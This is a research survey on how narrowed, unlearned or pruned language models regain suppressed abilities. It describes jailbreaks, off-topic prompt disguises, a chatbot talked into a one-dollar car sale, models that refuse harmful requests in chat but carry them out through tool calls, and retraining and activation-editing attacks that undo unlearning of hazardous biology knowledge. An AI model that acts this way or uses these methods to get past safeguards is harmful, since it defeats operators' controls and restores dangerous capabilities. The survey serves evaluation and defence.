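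The learning rate affects both kinds of loss. In the small Transformer, a higher rate made the collapse more severe, but much of that loss could reverse. Jain and colleagues found some evidence that a higher rate also does deeper damage. When they fine-tuned at one tenth of the pretraining rate instead of one hundredth, linear readouts recovered the old count less well in models that had rarely counted b's. A sharp drop in performance after fine-tuning at a high rate may combine the two effects.

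Training length matters because small disturbances accumulate. In the experiment with invented biographies, 25 passes through the new data caused a loss of about four percentage points that retraining could not reverse. Larger losses appeared when Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3 ten batches of 1,000 facts, with 20 passes through each. Accuracy on the first batch fell from 99.8% to 82.2% after the second batch, 39.5% after the fifth and 21.2% after the tenth. This steady decline resembles the slow loss in the small Transformer more than a sudden loss of access. But these scores were measured before any retraining, so some of the missing facts may still have been easy to recover.

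The breadth of the new data also matters. New facts whose answers all fall in one part of the range mainly hide old facts whose answers lie elsewhere, while new facts spread across the whole range weaken each old fact individually. A narrow classifier with a few dozen labels seems closer to the first case. If the pattern carries over, a developer can't rely on narrow fine-tuning alone to remove a model's general abilities.

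### How much can small models show?

Results from a model with three million weights that counts letters may not carry over well to one that can write software. Jain and colleagues say such work aims to develop concrete hypotheses, not necessarily to explain the success of large language models. They also made a wrapper unusually easy to learn by putting a shortcut into the data that required only adding one. Ordinary fine-tuning may offer no shortcut this simple. Palit and colleagues call their simplest model deliberately extreme and expect the spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

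This objection is strongest against claims about how often wrappers form and how few neurons they occupy. It is weaker against the broader claim that fine-tuning can suppress an ability rather than remove it, because the Llama and OLMo experiments support that claim without relying on the counting task.

Small models also make it practical to pretrain a reference model that never had the ability, such as the story model that never saw a twist. So the best measurements of how much training it takes to relearn an ability, compared with learning it for the first time, come from the least realistic models. The more realistic experiments mostly show that an ability returned, but not how long a model that never had it would have needed to learn it.

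The models in these studies had at most eight billion weights, about a quarter as many as Qwen3-32B. The abilities that returned were mainly recalling facts, classifying text and refusing requests. A developer who fine-tunes a general model into a classifier should still assume that its lost knowledge is recoverable until a serious attempt to recover it fails. The case for quick recovery is weaker for skills with many dependent steps, such as programming.

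## What can prompts, examples and jailbreaks bring back without changing the weights?

Retraining requires access to a model's weights, but most people use a narrowed model through a website or app, where they can change only the prompt. They may still be able to restore some abilities through in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its input. For example, a general model given a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one, will usually supply the missing label.

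Examples in a prompt can show a model which of its abilities to use, or teach it something its weights don't contain. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning, and separated the two by changing the examples' labels. With random labels, a model could still recognize the task as judging reviews, but it couldn't learn from the examples which reviews are positive. When the researchers removed the instructions and replaced each label with an arbitrary number, the model had to work out from the examples which number went with which kind of review.

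One study tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. Random labels worked about equally well at every model size, and even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about ten points above guessing after eight examples. Arbitrary labels worked poorly in small models and much better in large ones. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the study did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two effects to different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Removing one set made task recognition collapse, while removing the other mainly lowered accuracy.

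If a narrowed model does well after seeing correct examples, its weights may have kept the ability, or it may have learned the task from the prompt. Prompting it with randomly labelled examples instead would help to separate these explanations, because the model can't learn the right answers from them.

### When a model misjudges the task

Fine-tuning can change a model's guess about which task it faces while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, use a formula for the probability that a model gives response r to instruction i:

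P(r | i) = Σ P(r | c) · P(c | i)

The sum runs over the model's abilities c. The first factor is the probability that an ability produces the response, and the second is the probability that the instruction activates that ability.

Suppose a model gets 80% of trivia questions right when it treats them as trivia, and none right when it doesn't. If it treats 95% of the questions as trivia, it scores 76%. If fine-tuning it as a classifier lowers that share to 5%, its score falls to 4%, even though it would still get 80% right if it treated them all as trivia. A prompt that raises the share to 90% brings the score back to 72%.

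Kotha and colleagues proposed this account, which they called "task inference", and, according to Sun and colleagues, supported it with experiments on synthetic data and small Transformers. Palit and colleagues cite the same work as finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. The simplest model in their own paper shows why this could work. After its recall of the old facts had collapsed, the model still ranked the correct answer for most of them first among the answers in the old facts' half of the vocabulary. A prompt that steered the model to that half would, in principle, be enough to recover those answers.

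Sun and colleagues looked for the effect in larger models, which they trained on a series of language tasks. Afterwards, a model asked an entailment question might answer "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task in the series. The models regained their old accuracy when they were given the opening of a correct line of reasoning, but the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 needed up to 40% of the reasoning, and a Qwen2 model with half a billion weights needed 80%. Openings longer than about 20% can reveal information about the answer, so only the partial recovery at 20% is good evidence that the ability had survived.

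For each task, a program searched for meaningless text to add to each of 100 questions that a model had once answered correctly and now got wrong. With the added text, more than 90% of the answers became correct.

This figure probably overstates how much ability had survived. The search ran separately for each question and targeted either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct line of reasoning. The added text could therefore have given the model the answer, as with the optimised prompts that Feng and colleagues examined. This is less of a concern for the searches that targeted reasoning, because their target left out the answer.

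Prompts can also recover knowledge after unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports average recovery rates between 30.7% and 54.4% across six unlearning methods when only the prompt was changed. These prompts recovered far more than sampling many answers to the original question. Retraining can restore much more, as it did in five of the unlearned models that Ataee and Triantafillou tested.

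A prompt can fail to bring back a general ability even when it makes the task obvious. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a model with 13 billion weights, to answer "True" or "False" to entailment questions. They then gave it trivia questions, each preceded by a worked example. After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of the trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it answered more than 99% of requests for a German translation the same way. The fine-tuned model also replied "True" when asked to summarise a news story about a Grand Prix.

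The model learned the answer format before it learned much about entailment. At the start of fine-tuning, the real data produced almost the same weight changes as data with shuffled labels, which can teach only the format. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained a small, removable set of added inputs to learn the format, then trained the model itself. With those inputs removed, the model kept much more of its ability to learn from examples than the ordinary fine-tuned model did. A developer can avoid much of the loss this way, but the experiment doesn't show that a better prompt would have reversed it in the ordinary fine-tuned model.

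Fine-tuning may also weaken in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically that changing all the weights in a simplified form of attention can harm this ability. Changing only the "value" weights, which determine what information attention passes on, preserves it. How well examples work on a narrowed model may therefore depend on which weights the developer changed.

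### Assistants narrowed only by instructions

Many single-purpose assistants are general models with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well such instructions confine a model. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and asked each one factual questions from MMLU that it should have refused. They also reworded the questions to look relevant to the assistant's job while still asking for the same information. These are the English results for some of the models:

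| Model | Accepts on-topic requests | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 96.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Ghita and colleagues used a prompt to turn Qwen3-32B into a headline classifier. The model seems to stay on task when off-topic questions are asked plainly, but it refuses fewer than one in five when they are disguised. The test counts refusals and doesn't check whether the other answers were right. Still, the prompt doesn't change the weights, so there is little reason to expect worse answers than the original model would give.

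All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow their instructions better. Lei and colleagues used a further disguise to get even the high-scoring ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question. Accepting one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to accept others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53.0% after it had accepted a disguised one.

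Lei and colleagues conclude that models are easier to lead off topic when they reason before answering, but their figures are mixed. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B refused only 3.9% of disguised questions, while the related Qwen3-30B's refusal rate rose from 24.0% to 93.1%.

Operators can improve these results by adding a reminder of the system prompt after the user's message. This raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of on-topic requests. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of the requests it was supposed to handle.

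### Customer assistants that did other work

Some companies' assistants have publicly gone off topic, though some of the best-known cases are probably fake. In Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, software engineer Chris White says he noticed that the assistant on a California Chevrolet dealer's website was "powered by ChatGPT". He asked it for a Python program to see how general it was. According to VentureBeat, he asked for a program to solve the equations of fluid flow, and the assistant wrote one.

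The case shows that a customer could use the parent model's programming ability through a car dealer's website. It doesn't show whether the program worked, or how well the ability would have survived fine-tuning. Gizmodo identifies the vendor as Fullpath, which sells "ChatGPT-powered" assistants, and The Autopian says Fullpath had reportedly "tuned" ChatGPT for car sales. "Tuned" could mean fine-tuning or just a set of instructions.

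Another visitor got the same assistant to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT error offers customer a Chevy for $1* reports that the dealer's staff noticed and fixed the fault. The episode shows that a customer could override the operator's instructions, but agreeing to a bad deal is little evidence of a hidden ability.

The parcel company DPD had a similar problem in January 2024, when its assistant wrote a poem about its own shortcomings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). Writing poems is outside a parcel assistant's task, but the customer only had to ask for one. DPD disabled the assistant soon afterward.

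In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to answer questions unrelated to shopping, according to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*. The article also relays unverified claims from Reddit users that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude behind a simple keyword filter. A source told Fast Company that McDonald's had found no evidence to support viral posts that appeared to show its assistant debugging code, and that the screenshots were believed to be fraudulent. Chipotle said that a similar post about its own assistant was Photoshopped, and that the assistant doesn't use generative AI and can't write code.

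A strange answer can also come from a prewritten script rather than a hidden ability. In 2026, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths began talking about its "mother". Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* reports that the remarks appear to have come from scripts people wrote years earlier.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. If the answer is correct and the input didn't supply the information, the ability must have survived the refusal training. A wrong answer shows only that the model stopped refusing. A failed jailbreak is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because another one might work.

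Refusal training works most of the time in recent models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless ones, so it wasn't refusing everything. The test mixed direct requests with adversarial ones, which made up about half of all conversations, so the 5.3% failure rate on harmful requests isn't a jailbreak success rate. If half of the clearly harmful conversations were adversarial and all the failures fell among them, the failure rate for those conversations would be about 11%.

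A model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out through a tool call, which is a command it issues to other software. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found this pattern with unsafe requests in five models, using a test of 2,304 prompts. In some cases, a model made the tool call for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

The internal signal associated with refusal was weaker during tool calls in four of the five models. Restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, so other causes must matter too. The experiment is good evidence that a model that refuses a request in chat isn't necessarily unable to carry it out. But choosing a harmful command from the available tools may require less knowledge than writing detailed instructions, so the results don't measure how much hazardous knowledge the models have.

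### Supplying the missing knowledge

An ability that is absent from the weights can still appear in a model's behaviour if the prompt supplies what is missing. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and x a question about the removed subject, ununlearning means finding some added text for which

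M′(added text + x) ≈ M(x)

Their example is a model that knows what ears, eyes, tails, size, stripes and galloping are. It defines a cat as an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can write that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove stripes or size, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

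The same argument applies to a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training, and no unlearning method could remove the word more thoroughly than that. *UnUnlearning* reports no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* found that models pretrained on filtered data could still use hazardous knowledge when the prompt contained it.

How much a prompt can restore depends on how well the model can learn from it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge, such as the legal system of an invented country, and puts all the necessary material in the prompt. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a test without the material, the success rate was below 1%, so the supplied text accounts for nearly all the successes. Many failures came from ignoring or misapplying that text.

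Newer models may do better than GPT-5.1, but better prompting methods don't seem to solve the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over supplying the full text. A definition of a tiger is far easier to use than a legal code, so ununlearning probably works best when the missing knowledge is small and the model already understands everything related to it.

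Unlearning sometimes accidentally stops a model from using information in its prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives an example where models couldn't answer a question about a removed fact even when the prompt stated the fact. The paper treats this as a defect and fixes it by training the unlearned model to match the original model's answers whenever the prompt contains the evidence. The fix makes sense for an assistant that must read customers' documents, but when the removed knowledge is hazardous, it removes a barrier that the developer may have wanted to keep.

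A person also has to know what to supply. Anyone who can write out everything the model lacks already has the knowledge, and gains only the model's help in applying it. A search tool helps by finding the text for them. The material must also fit in the model's context, which is the amount of text it can process at once. The prompts in CL-bench averaged about 10,400 tokens and ran up to 65,000. Because the weights don't change, the model loses the knowledge as soon as the text leaves its context.

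Operators can also filter a model's inputs and outputs. Shumailov and colleagues argue that removing knowledge from a model must be combined with continuous filtering of attempts to bring it back. They expect these filters to have limits too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. An operator who keeps the weights private can still check every request and reply, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a filter.

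## How much retraining undoes unlearning?

For most of the unlearning methods that researchers have tested, retraining on between five and a few hundred examples restores most of the lost score, provided the examples come from the forgotten subject or a related one. Researchers disagree about whether unrelated text works too. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it, and some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, so a customer may be able to retrain a model without having its weights.

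### Three families of unlearning

Gradient ascent has the simplest objective. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x, training minimises

L_GA = log π(y | x)

averaged over the forget set. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore goes on changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, which helps to explain why gradient ascent so often wrecks a model.

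Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, avoids some of this damage. It comes from a family of methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another, but it uses only the unwanted answer. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss can be written as

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant. Compared with gradient ascent, each training step pushes the probability down with a strength of

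w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses β = 0.1. At that setting, w is still 0.67 when the text has become a thousand times less probable, but only 0.002 when it has become 10³⁰ times less probable. A 300-token passage becomes that improbable if the probability of each token falls by about a fifth. The push then fades, and the model has a better chance of staying intact.

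DPO, a related method, adds a preferred answer such as "I don't know" and trains the model to favour it over the text to be forgotten. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and divides the text's log-probability by its length.

RMU works on the model's activations instead of its output. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's activations at the same layer, and u a random direction. For forget-set text x_f and retain-set text x_r, RMU minimises

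L_RMU = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where c and α are constants. The first term pulls the activations for all hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were.

The random direction has to stay the same throughout training. Dang and colleagues tested this with a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B. With a fixed direction, the average score on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new direction at every step, the updates largely cancelled out and the score fell only to 53.1%.

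They also followed the usual practice for RMU of changing only one weight matrix in each of three early layers. All other weights, including every weight in the later layers, are the same as in the parent model.

### Retraining on part of the forgotten material

How would we know that a fact had really left the weights? Deeb and Roger give a formal criterion. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

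I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity carries no information about the other. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the parent's weights would have been slightly different, but after perfect unlearning the difference would be gone, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so the researchers estimate it with the test on held-out facts. They mainly used Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and their questions covered the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and invented birthdays. They made the model unlearn the facts using plain prose, then retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others.

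One study compared three unlearning methods, which were RMU, training on false statements, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. For the main results, the researchers set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. On all three sets of facts from pretraining, the unlearned models, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the parent model had after the same retraining.

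Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU beyond the 5% limit, until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%. It also often worked on models they had unlearned with no retain term at all. Protecting the model's other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the forgotten facts survived.

Deeb and Roger also tried to build a model that would defeat their test, by hiding individual facts instead of a whole subject. First they taught a model invented birthdays while training only the first half of its layers. Then they trained only the second half to forget some of the birthdays and keep the rest. This left accuracy at 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%. The facts were certainly still in the first half of the layers, so the test gave the right answer, but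 they are unsure how far this carries over to more natural cases.

In the main comparison, only the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by ordinary fine-tuning, were hard to recover. After gradient difference or training on false statements, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance, so these methods may have removed most of this information. After RMU, the rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easier to reverse, but they tested only one set of facts learned this way.

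*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether retraining can bring back unlearned text that the retraining data leave out. The researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, forget ten of the fictitious authors in TOFU. They then retrained it on questions that omitted one chosen book by each author, and checked whether its answers included that book's title. One model had learned that an author wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After retraining on questions that named only the first book, it produced the second title again.

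Retraining undid the unlearning more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief. Success fell as the unlearning went on longer. Longer gradient ascent may therefore remove more, but general damage to the model could also explain the decline. Success also fell when retraining ran past 40 steps. In a similar test with Llama 2 and the Harry Potter books, the retraining text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model still recovered the name.

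### Retraining on related text

Someone who wants to recover hazardous knowledge may have none of the forgotten material, but can easily find public text on the same subject. Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions that their unlearned models could no longer answer, found public articles related to them, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that this text didn't directly answer any test question. After retraining the models, they asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had a language model grade the responses.

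In one published example, the grade for an answer fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after retraining on two public articles. But the grade reflects how relevant the answer is to the question, and the unlearned model had produced garbled text. Training on any well-written prose might have raised the grade by making the model fluent again, even if the model recovered no facts.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) retrained versions of Zephyr-7B that had undergone unlearning, using very small sets of texts. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

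| Method | After unlearning | After 5 texts from the forget set | After 10 general biology texts | Recovery fraction with the 10 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 0.92 |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 0.80 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 0.66 |

The recovery fractions are calculated from the published scores. With 1,000 general biology texts, all three models recovered completely.

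Ten texts can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must have kept most of this knowledge. Łucki and colleagues call the texts "unrelated", which is a little misleading because they come from WMDP's retain set of general biology papers. That set excludes the papers in the forget set and the topics of the test questions. The experiment shows that the retraining text doesn't need to contain the answers, but it doesn't show that text on any subject would work.

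Łucki and colleagues included DPO as an example of ordinary refusal training. RMU was supposed to be safer than DPO because it aims to remove the knowledge itself, but it was easier to reverse. They note that RMU's creators had already found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could undo it. Their new finding was that a small amount of text was enough, and that this text could come from outside the forget set.

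Two further tests support this reading because they don't change the model's weights and so can't teach it anything lasting. In the first, the researchers calculated the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer, then removed that direction while the unlearned model was running. This brought the RMU model to 64.7%, slightly above the original, and the NPO model to 45.1%. In the second, they optimised a prompt prefix on six questions, which raised the RMU model's score across the whole test to 53.9%. RMU's creators had tried adversarial prompts that weren't designed specifically for RMU.

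### How few training steps are enough?

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and saved the model at eight stages of each. Adding one public model gave them 65 models to test. On each, they tried 11 ways of recovering the biology knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights.

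The fine-tuning runs lasted at most 16 steps and used at most 128 examples, but every method that preserved the model's general ability lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

The table gives the biology scores for five of the methods. Representation rerouting pushes activations for hazardous text away from their original direction, ELM trains a model to write as if it didn't know the subject, and TAR is designed to resist retraining. The last column gives a score for written answers, and this score falls when a model loses fluency.

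| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt | Best change to activations or weights | Written answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Changing the internals of a model trained with representation rerouting raised its score by 40 points, while the best prompt raised it by only two. A developer who had tested only prompts would have been far too confident in releasing the weights.

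TAR held up much better than the others, but it had ruined the model. Che and colleagues measure this trade-off with an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP score − fall in general score) / (original WMDP score − chance)

Written answers make up half of the general score, and MMLU and another multiple-choice test make up a quarter each. TAR lowered the WMDP score by 0.42 and the general score by 0.38, so its unlearning score is (0.42 − 0.38) / (0.70 − 0.25), or about 0.09. Representation rerouting scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1.

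Retraining tests can also be useful for models whose weights stay private. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompting method it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use retraining to cautiously estimate what an unknown prompt might recover, though the estimate would have been too low for five of these models.

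### Does unrelated text work?

The 2024 experiments by Hu, by Łucki, and by Deeb and Roger all used models with at most eight billion weights. Their main finding has held up in later tests by Che and colleagues and in 2026 work by Ataee and Triantafillou, who found almost complete recovery in every model that unlearning had changed without wrecking it. The claim that retraining works even on text unrelated to the forgotten subject has weaker support.

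Dang and colleagues used their variants of the unlearning method RMU on Zephyr-7B, then retrained the models on between 5 and 1,000 examples. The variants add a chosen direction to the original activations instead of replacing them. Retraining on a few texts from the forget set, or on related texts from the same field, restored the forgotten knowledge, but retraining on Wikipedia articles did not.

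An informal experiment from August 2026 suggests the opposite. It fine-tuned six unlearned versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | Biology score before | Biology score after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
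|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

All six biology scores rose, but the last increase is hard to interpret. Gradient difference had lowered MMLU to the level of guessing, and the mathematics training raised it by about 30 points, so the model may simply have regained its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. That doesn't explain the other five gains, because in those cases MMLU hardly rose or fell below its earlier level.

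The scores probably overstate how much usable knowledge came back. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text, regardless of which multiple-choice answers they picked. For the two RMU models, the experimenter read the models' explanations on questions where their answers had changed after a different intervention, which removed a direction from the activations. Only 40% to 47% of those explanations supported the correct choice. Some of this shortfall reflects a general weakness of the unlearned models, since the share was only 60% to 63% on questions they had answered correctly all along. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern. Even so, RMU's 41-point gain is too large to dismiss as an effect of the test format.

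Differences in the models and unlearning methods may be enough to explain why retraining on mathematics worked when retraining on Wikipedia failed. The choice of Wikipedia text may also matter. Dang and colleagues had used Wikipedia as their retain set, so unlearning had already trained the models to process such text almost exactly as the parent model did. More training on it would do little to push the weights towards undoing the scrambling. Che and colleagues also used Wikipedia both as retain data and for their unrelated fine-tuning. The effects of that fine-tuning were more like those of their simpler prompting methods than those of retraining on biology papers.

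But this can't be the whole explanation. Łucki and colleagues trained their NPO and DPO models to keep answering questions written from WMDP's general biology papers, yet retraining on ten texts from the same collection still restored much of the forgotten knowledge.

The form of the text may matter as well as its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that syntax is the main driver of relearning and that a shared topic plays only a limited role. If the forget set repeats the same sentence patterns, unlearning may tie the suppression to those patterns, and training on other text that shares them can then undo it. In the paper's experiments, varying the structure of the forget set more consistently reduced this kind of recovery. School mathematics problems are questions with answers, so they resemble a test in form more than encyclopedia articles do. This might help explain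 the August result, but nobody has tested it on those six models.

Another result from Dang and colleagues counts against topic as the deciding factor. They had trained models to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, pushing both in the same direction. When they retrained one model on just five cybersecurity texts from the forget set, its biology score rose from 26.8% to 58.1%. The two subjects have little in common, but the model had learned to suppress them in the same way, so training it to handle cybersecurity normally again seems to have removed the suppression for both.

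A failed attempt with Wikipedia also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In the same study, removing one direction at each layer restored four models' scores on the biology questions to between 62.5% and 63.8%, close to the original 63.9%. Retraining one of these models on five texts from the biology forget set had lowered its biology score from 29.7% to 25.3% and its MMLU score by more than seven points, so the retraining had probably damaged the model, and gentler settings might have worked.

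The evidence so far suggests that retraining on unrelated text can sometimes undo unlearning, but less reliably than retraining on related text. Developers testing an unlearned model should therefore retrain it on material close to the forgotten subject, since a test with Wikipedia alone could easily miss knowledge the model still has.

### Recovery compared across experiments

The table gives recovery fractions where the published scores are sufficient to calculate them. Deeb and Roger's figure is a ratio to the retrained parent, and Hu and colleagues' figure is the share of attempts that recovered a missing title, so neither is directly comparable with the others.

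| Experiment | Model and size | Unlearning method | Retraining data and budget | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Llama 3, 8 billion | RMU, gradient difference, false statements | 628 questions on other forgotten facts, up to 6 epochs | At least 88% of the parent's accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues | Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | Gradient ascent | Part of the forget set, up to about 40 steps | Over 70% of attempts after brief unlearning |
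| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr, 7 billion | RMU | 10 general biology texts | 0.92 |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr, 7 billion | NPO | 10 general biology texts | 0.66 |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Six methods that kept general ability | Up to 128 examples, 16 steps | More than 30 of the 38 to 46 points lost |
| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr, 7 billion | RMU variant with a random direction | 5 texts from the forget set, 3 epochs | 0.87 |
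| Dang and colleagues | Zephyr, 7 billion | RMU variants | Up to 1,000 Wikipedia texts, 3 epochs | No meaningful recovery |
| School mathematics test, August 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion | RMU | GSM8K problems | 0.92 |
| School mathematics test, August 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion | NPO | GSM8K problems | 0.48, with incoherent writing |

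## What returns after a pruned or quantized model is retrained?

Unlearning keeps all of a model's weights, so the forgotten knowledge can remain in them. Pruning deletes weights, but retraining can still reverse much of the loss. A version of Qwen3-32B with half its weights removed can regain part of its general knowledge from training on financial headlines alone, provided the training data include written reasoning. When only a sixth of the weights remain, the model's general scores are near chance after the same kind of training.

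### Pruning by weight, width and depth

Weight pruning, also called sparse pruning, sets individual weights to zero. A common method called Wanda gives the weight that connects input j to output i the score

s_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the size of input j over a sample of text. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.2 on an input of size 1 scores 0.2. Wanda deletes the first of these sooner, although it is the larger weight.

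Width pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or other channels, which makes the weight matrices smaller. Depth pruning removes entire layers. Both make a model faster on ordinary hardware, whereas setting individual weights to zero throughout a matrix usually doesn't.

A model can survive the loss of a layer because each layer only adds something to a running total:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l)

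If a layer adds little to its input, removing it barely changes what the next layer receives. There is always some difference, though, so the later layers receive inputs they weren't trained on. Healing, a short training run after pruning, lets them adjust.

### Knowledge survives the loss of many layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion weights. They removed the run of consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike, then retrained each model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The Llama 2 models kept nearly their full MMLU scores until 45% to 55% of their layers were gone, and then their scores fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

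Healing made only a modest difference to these scores, because removing carefully chosen layers had done little damage. Cruder pruning gives better evidence of recovery. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of the largest Llama 2 model, except the last one, its MMLU score fell quickly towards chance. After healing, it was close to the score of the carefully pruned version. A short run on general web text is unlikely to have taught the model MMLU's 57 subjects, so the knowledge must have survived in the remaining layers. The researchers conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where layers were removed and adds little new knowledge.

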